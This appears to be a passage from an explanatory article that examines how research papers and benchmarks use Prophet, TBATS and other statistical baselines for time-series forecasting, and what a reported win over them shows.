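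Puindi and Silva provide a small test of how much accuracy TBATS loses without weather data, although for air pollution instead of utility demand. They forecast hourly nitrogen dioxide in the Portuguese town of Paredes, which has daily and weekly cycles. Over 24 hours, TBATS had a MAPE of 17.6%. Their own model, TSCov, had a MAPE of 3.9% with the observed temperature, humidity and wind speed, and 7.8% when it predicted them. Using observed weather halved TSCov's apparent error, which is a reason to distrust load tests that use observed weather.

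Over the first nine hours, TBATS had a lower RMSE (3.9) than TSCov with observed weather (4.2), but over the full day its RMSE was higher (11.4 compared with 4.5). One would expect this from a method that uses the latest values but not the coming weather. However, TSCov had a lower MAPE from the start, and the forecasts covered only one day.

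## How research papers use the two methods, and what a reported win shows

Prophet has been a baseline for neural forecasters since at least 2020, when a paper on long-horizon forecasting compared a new network with Prophet, ARIMA and several other networks. A 2026 paper on forecasting agents still uses Prophet and ARIMA as its only statistical baselines. How much a win over them shows depends on the data each method received and which other baselines the researchers ran.

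### Informer and the linear models that followed

*Informer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) adapts the transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, to forecast hundreds of steps ahead. A standard transformer compares every observation in its input with every other, so doubling the input quadruples the computation. Informer makes the full comparison only for the observations that seem to matter most, and it produces the whole forecast at once instead of one step at a time. According to the paper, most earlier methods were designed for 48 steps or fewer. When a recurrent network was used to forecast hourly temperatures at an electricity substation, its errors rose sharply beyond 48 steps.

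The results table in the Informer paper includes four other neural networks but only two statistical methods, ARIMA and Prophet. Prophet was a reasonable choice for long horizons because it computes each future value directly from a fitted curve, so errors do not build up from one step to the next. But the table has no seasonal naive forecast, so readers cannot tell how much of Informer's accuracy came from repeating the daily cycle.

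In 2023, Zeng and colleagues challenged the transformers with two much simpler models, which Krupakar and Kandappan (2025) describe in *A Review of the Long Horizon Forecasting Problem in Time Series Analysis*. N-Linear subtracts the last observed value from the input, applies a single linear layer and adds the value back. D-Linear separates the trend from the remainder and applies a linear layer to each. If the input covers at least one season, a linear layer can exactly reproduce the seasonal naive forecast, the baseline missing from Informer's table, by giving a weight of 1 to the value one season earlier and 0 to all the others.

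Transformers later regained the lead when PatchTST, which groups neighbouring observations into patches before comparing them, did better than D-Linear on the same datasets. By then, D-Linear provided a stronger baseline than Prophet.

### A forecasting agent with two statistical baselines

In *Learning Agentic Time Series Forecasting via Trajectory Distillation and Memory-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to forecast using tools. The agent, Cast-R1, first runs diagnostic tests on a series, then gets a forecast from one of four methods (ARIMA, Chronos, PatchTST or iTransformer) and revises that forecast.

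Tao and colleagues compared Cast-R1 with 15 other methods on ten datasets of transformer oil temperatures, wind power and electricity prices. Prophet had the highest mean squared error (MSE) on five datasets, and ARIMA, the only other statistical baseline, had the highest on three. The table shows the MSE on half of the datasets.

| Dataset | History per forecast | Prophet | ARIMA | Best of the 15 | Cast-R1 |
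|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil temperature, hourly (ETTh1) | 96 hours | 46.7 | 10.9 | 7.5 | 6.1 |
| Oil temperature, 15-minute (ETTm1) | 24 hours | 12.2 | 9.9 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Wind power, 15-minute | 24 hours | 8,071 | 2,167 | 1,354 | 1,332 |
| French electricity price, hourly | 168 hours | 1,024 | 964 | 787 | 777 |
| US electricity price (PJM), hourly | 168 hours | 53.8 | 149.3 | 26.5 | 26.9 |

On wind power, Cast-R1's MSE was 84% lower than Prophet's but only 2% lower than the best competitor's. Averaged over all ten datasets, it was 57% lower than Prophet's and 8% lower than that of the best competitor on each dataset. Tao and colleagues report the 8% figure, so their main claim does not depend on Prophet's weakness. They also caution that small differences would need repeated runs to confirm.

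Reductions in MSE also look larger than reductions in the error measures used for most business forecasts. The 84% reduction in MSE on wind power corresponds to a reduction of about 59% in RMSE.

Prophet's poor results are probably largely due to the short histories. Tao and colleagues gave all methods the same input window, which is only one day long for the 15-minute data. With so little data, Prophet would by default leave out even the daily pattern and fit only a trend line with a few bends. For the hourly oil temperatures, the last possible changepoint comes about 19 hours before the end of the window, and the forecast extends the final slope for 96 hours. Tao and colleagues write that the baselines follow official settings, but they do not list the settings for Prophet or ARIMA.

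With the same 96-hour window, Prophet would have less information than the trained networks. PatchTST and the other networks had already learned from the training data, which for ETTh1 cover about 10,450 hours, while Prophet would be fitted to only the 96 hours. In Simeone's test on Texas load, a longer history roughly halved Prophet's error. Tao and colleagues could have fitted Prophet to all the data up to each forecast date, as a company would.

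Prophet was worst on five datasets by MSE but on only three by MAE, which may be because its trend sometimes drifts far from the actual values and causes a few very large errors.

### A table with both Prophet and TBATS

*Adaptive Fuzzy Time Series Forecasting via Partially Asymmetric Convolution and Sub-Sliding Window* (Li, 2025) compares a new convolutional network with 19 other methods, including Prophet and TBATS, on 43 datasets. The table below gives the mean MAE on four of the datasets.

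| Dataset | Simple exponential smoothing | TBATS | Prophet | Li's network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US births, daily | 1,192 | 399 | 1,545 | 469 |
| M4 competition, daily | 178 | 177 | 613 | 61 |
| Electricity use, hourly | 846 | 574 | 463 | 203 |
| Australian electricity demand, half-hourly | 660 | 371 | 325 | 39 |

Li's TBATS figures appear to be copied from the Monash archive's 2021 tables. The tables report TBATS on five datasets, and Li's MAE matches theirs to the last digit on all five. In describing the baselines, Li credits an earlier paper for the results of five neural methods but gives no source for the TBATS figures.

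It is unclear who produced the Prophet figures or with what settings, because the archive's 2021 tables do not include Prophet and Li's text lists 18 baselines without mentioning it. The births result is suspicious because Prophet's error was larger than that of simple exponential smoothing, which does not model seasonality. Prophet should suit this series, a large daily total with 20 years of history and fewer births at weekends.

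On the M4 series, Prophet's error was more than three times that of simple exponential smoothing. This result is easier to believe because the forecasts reach only 14 days ahead and many of the series have little seasonality. The latest level therefore matters most, and Prophet does not start its forecast from that level.

Prophet had a lower error than TBATS on both electricity datasets in the table, but the Prophet figures aren't reliable, so the result is only a reason to run both methods. Reliable figures would be useful to utilities because few studies compare the two directly.

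Copying baseline results saves computing time and prevents a researcher from weakening a baseline by running it carelessly. But the comparison is fair only if the new method forecasts the same dates over the same horizon. On the M4 daily data, Li's network had an error about a third as large as that of TBATS or simple exponential smoothing. A gain that large on a well-studied dataset could mean that the network had an easier task, such as forecasting one day ahead instead of 14. Li writes that the network feeds its own predictions back in as inputs to avoid leaking later data, which should rule this out. Rerunning one or two of the baselines in the same code would have checked this directly.

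### What the main benchmarks use

Developers of foundation models now often report results on two public benchmarks. Salesforce's GIFT-Eval contains about 144,000 time series. Amazon's fev-bench has 100 forecasting tasks, 46 of which include outside variables.

Neither benchmark originally included Prophet or TBATS as a baseline. Both used naive and seasonal naive forecasts and automatic versions of ARIMA, exponential smoothing and Theta (a method closely related to exponential smoothing with a trend). A high rank on either leaderboard is therefore only indirect evidence that a model would beat Prophet or TBATS.

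TBATS may be absent from GIFT-Eval because it is slow to fit. At the speed Bandara and colleagues measured on hourly data, fitting 144,000 series would take 1,000 hours on one machine, though most GIFT-Eval series are much shorter than the ones they timed.

The omission matters most for hourly data. The automatic methods can each follow the daily or the weekly cycle, but not both. Adding TBATS or MSTL would test whether a foundation model does better than a local method that follows both cycles. For tasks with outside variables, Prophet or a Fourier regression could use the same inputs as the new model, including holidays and prices.

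Another benchmark, *TFB* (2024), includes statistical methods alongside machine learning and deep learning to avoid bias against any of them. It tests 21 methods on 8,068 univariate series. However, including a statistical method does not guarantee it a fair test. The rules of the *Leaderboard for univariate time series forecasting*, which uses the same number of series, set the input window at 1.25 times the horizon, or 60 hours for hourly data and about 22 months for monthly data. A local method fitted only to that window could not learn a weekly cycle from the hourly data, and Prophet would by default leave out the yearly pattern in the monthly data.

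### Is Prophet an easy opponent?

Critics object that researchers choose Prophet because it is well known and easy to beat. The results support the claim that it is easy to beat. Prophet came last of 25 methods on Field Nation's marketplace data, had the highest MSE on half of Tao and colleagues' datasets, and did badly on the M4 daily series in Li's table. A clear reason is that Prophet does not adjust for its recent errors and can extend a slope estimated from very little data.

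These results do not show that researchers choose Prophet to win. Tao and colleagues included 13 other methods besides Prophet and ARIMA, several of them much stronger. They may have kept the two because earlier papers used them and reviewers expect to see them. But a reader who looks only at the Prophet row will overestimate the improvement.

Comparisons with Prophet are worth reporting because practitioners know it. A manager who has used Prophet for years can interpret "20% better than Prophet" more easily than the same claim about an unfamiliar method. But familiarity does not make Prophet harder to beat, and the manager also needs to know whether the researchers' Prophet model resembles the company's own. A win over Prophet run with default settings on four days of data is weak evidence that a new method would beat a Prophet model with three years of sales and a list of promotions.

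One of the main reasons to use Prophet is that it can model holiday effects. For a retailer, an accurate forecast for the week of Black Friday may be worth more than a small improvement on ordinary days. Many research tests do not measure this benefit. Transformer oil temperatures have no obvious holiday effect, and the dates attached to the M4 series carry no usable calendar information.

Using Prophet as a baseline is easiest to defend for companies that already run it. They have to decide whether to replace it, so they need to know how much a new model improves on their current forecasts, even if those forecasts are poor. But the comparison also needs simple alternatives. If Islam and Mohammed had tested only a neural network against Field Nation's existing method, they would have missed that a three-month average also beat that method.

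Prophet is therefore useful as an additional baseline, but a win over Prophet alone is weak evidence for a new method. The method may still be no better than exponential smoothing, which is faster and just as easy to run.

### When exponential smoothing beats the new methods

*SynForecast* (Sprangers, Challu and colleagues, November 2026) shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. The paper presents software that generates artificial time series for training neural networks. The researchers tested two small models, the neural network N-HiTS and the decision-tree method LightGBM, on real M4 series. They trained each model on artificial data and on the real series separately, and also trained N-HiTS on one and then the other. The baselines were the seasonal naive forecast and AutoETS, an automatic version of exponential smoothing.

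They used five data frequencies, each with a short and a full history. AutoETS had the lowest mean MASE in seven of these ten settings, and the seasonal naive forecast had the lowest in two. The table gives the full-history results.

| Frequency | Seasonal naive | AutoETS | Best trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly | 1.195 | 1.603 | 1.412 |
| Daily | 1.441 | 1.205 | 1.150 |
| Weekly | 1.218 | 0.572 | 0.581 |
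| Monthly | 1.260 | 0.953 | 1.149 |
| Quarterly | 1.595 | 1.161 | 1.552 |

The trained models would have won at four of the five frequencies if Sprangers and colleagues had used only the seasonal naive forecast as a baseline, and at two if they had used only AutoETS. Against both baselines, the models won only on daily data. Sprangers and colleagues do not consider that a clear win because the lead of 0.055 had a standard error of 0.032.

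Readers can also use the table to interpret the GIFT-Eval and fev-bench leaderboards, which report errors relative to the seasonal naive forecast. On the monthly series here, AutoETS's error was 24% lower than the seasonal naive forecast's. A new model that beat the seasonal naive forecast by 24% on similar data would therefore only match AutoETS, a method from the early 2000s.

Sprangers and colleagues list several limits to their result:

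- The networks were about 700 times smaller than Chronos-2. On GIFT-Eval and fev-bench, much larger pretrained models have beaten the statistical baselines.
- They did not tune the trained models. On hourly data with full histories, training N-HiTS for 1,000 steps instead of 300 was enough to match the seasonal naive forecast.
- The models saw only the most recent stretch of data, equal in length to the horizon. For weekly data that was 13 weeks, a quarter of the yearly cycle.
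- All the test series came from M4, and Sprangers and colleagues work for Nixtla, which develops the software.

The result is therefore not evidence against current foundation models, nor is it direct evidence about Prophet or TBATS, which the study did not include.

In a separate experiment, Sprangers and colleagues added a sudden change of level to artificial monthly series. When the change came six months before the forecast, AutoETS adapted to it far better than N-HiTS or the seasonal naive forecast. A business series with such jumps needs a baseline whose level can adapt, so TBATS is a better choice than Prophet.

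### Questions to ask about a reported win

- Is there a seasonal naive forecast in the table? Informer's table had none, which left open how much of its accuracy came from the daily cycle.
- How much history did Prophet or TBATS receive? Tao and colleagues' windows of one to seven days were too short for Prophet to learn a weekly pattern by default.
- How large is the lead over the best baseline? Cast-R1's average advantage was 57% over Prophet but 8% over the strongest competitor.
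- Did the researchers run the baselines themselves, on the same dates and horizon? Li's TBATS figures match an older publication, and the source of the Prophet figures is unknown.
- Would another standard baseline change the result? In the study by Sprangers and colleagues, adding AutoETS to the seasonal naive forecast cut the trained models' wins with full histories from four to one.
- Can any of the local methods follow all the seasonal cycles in the data? On hourly series in GIFT-Eval, the original statistical baselines could follow only one.
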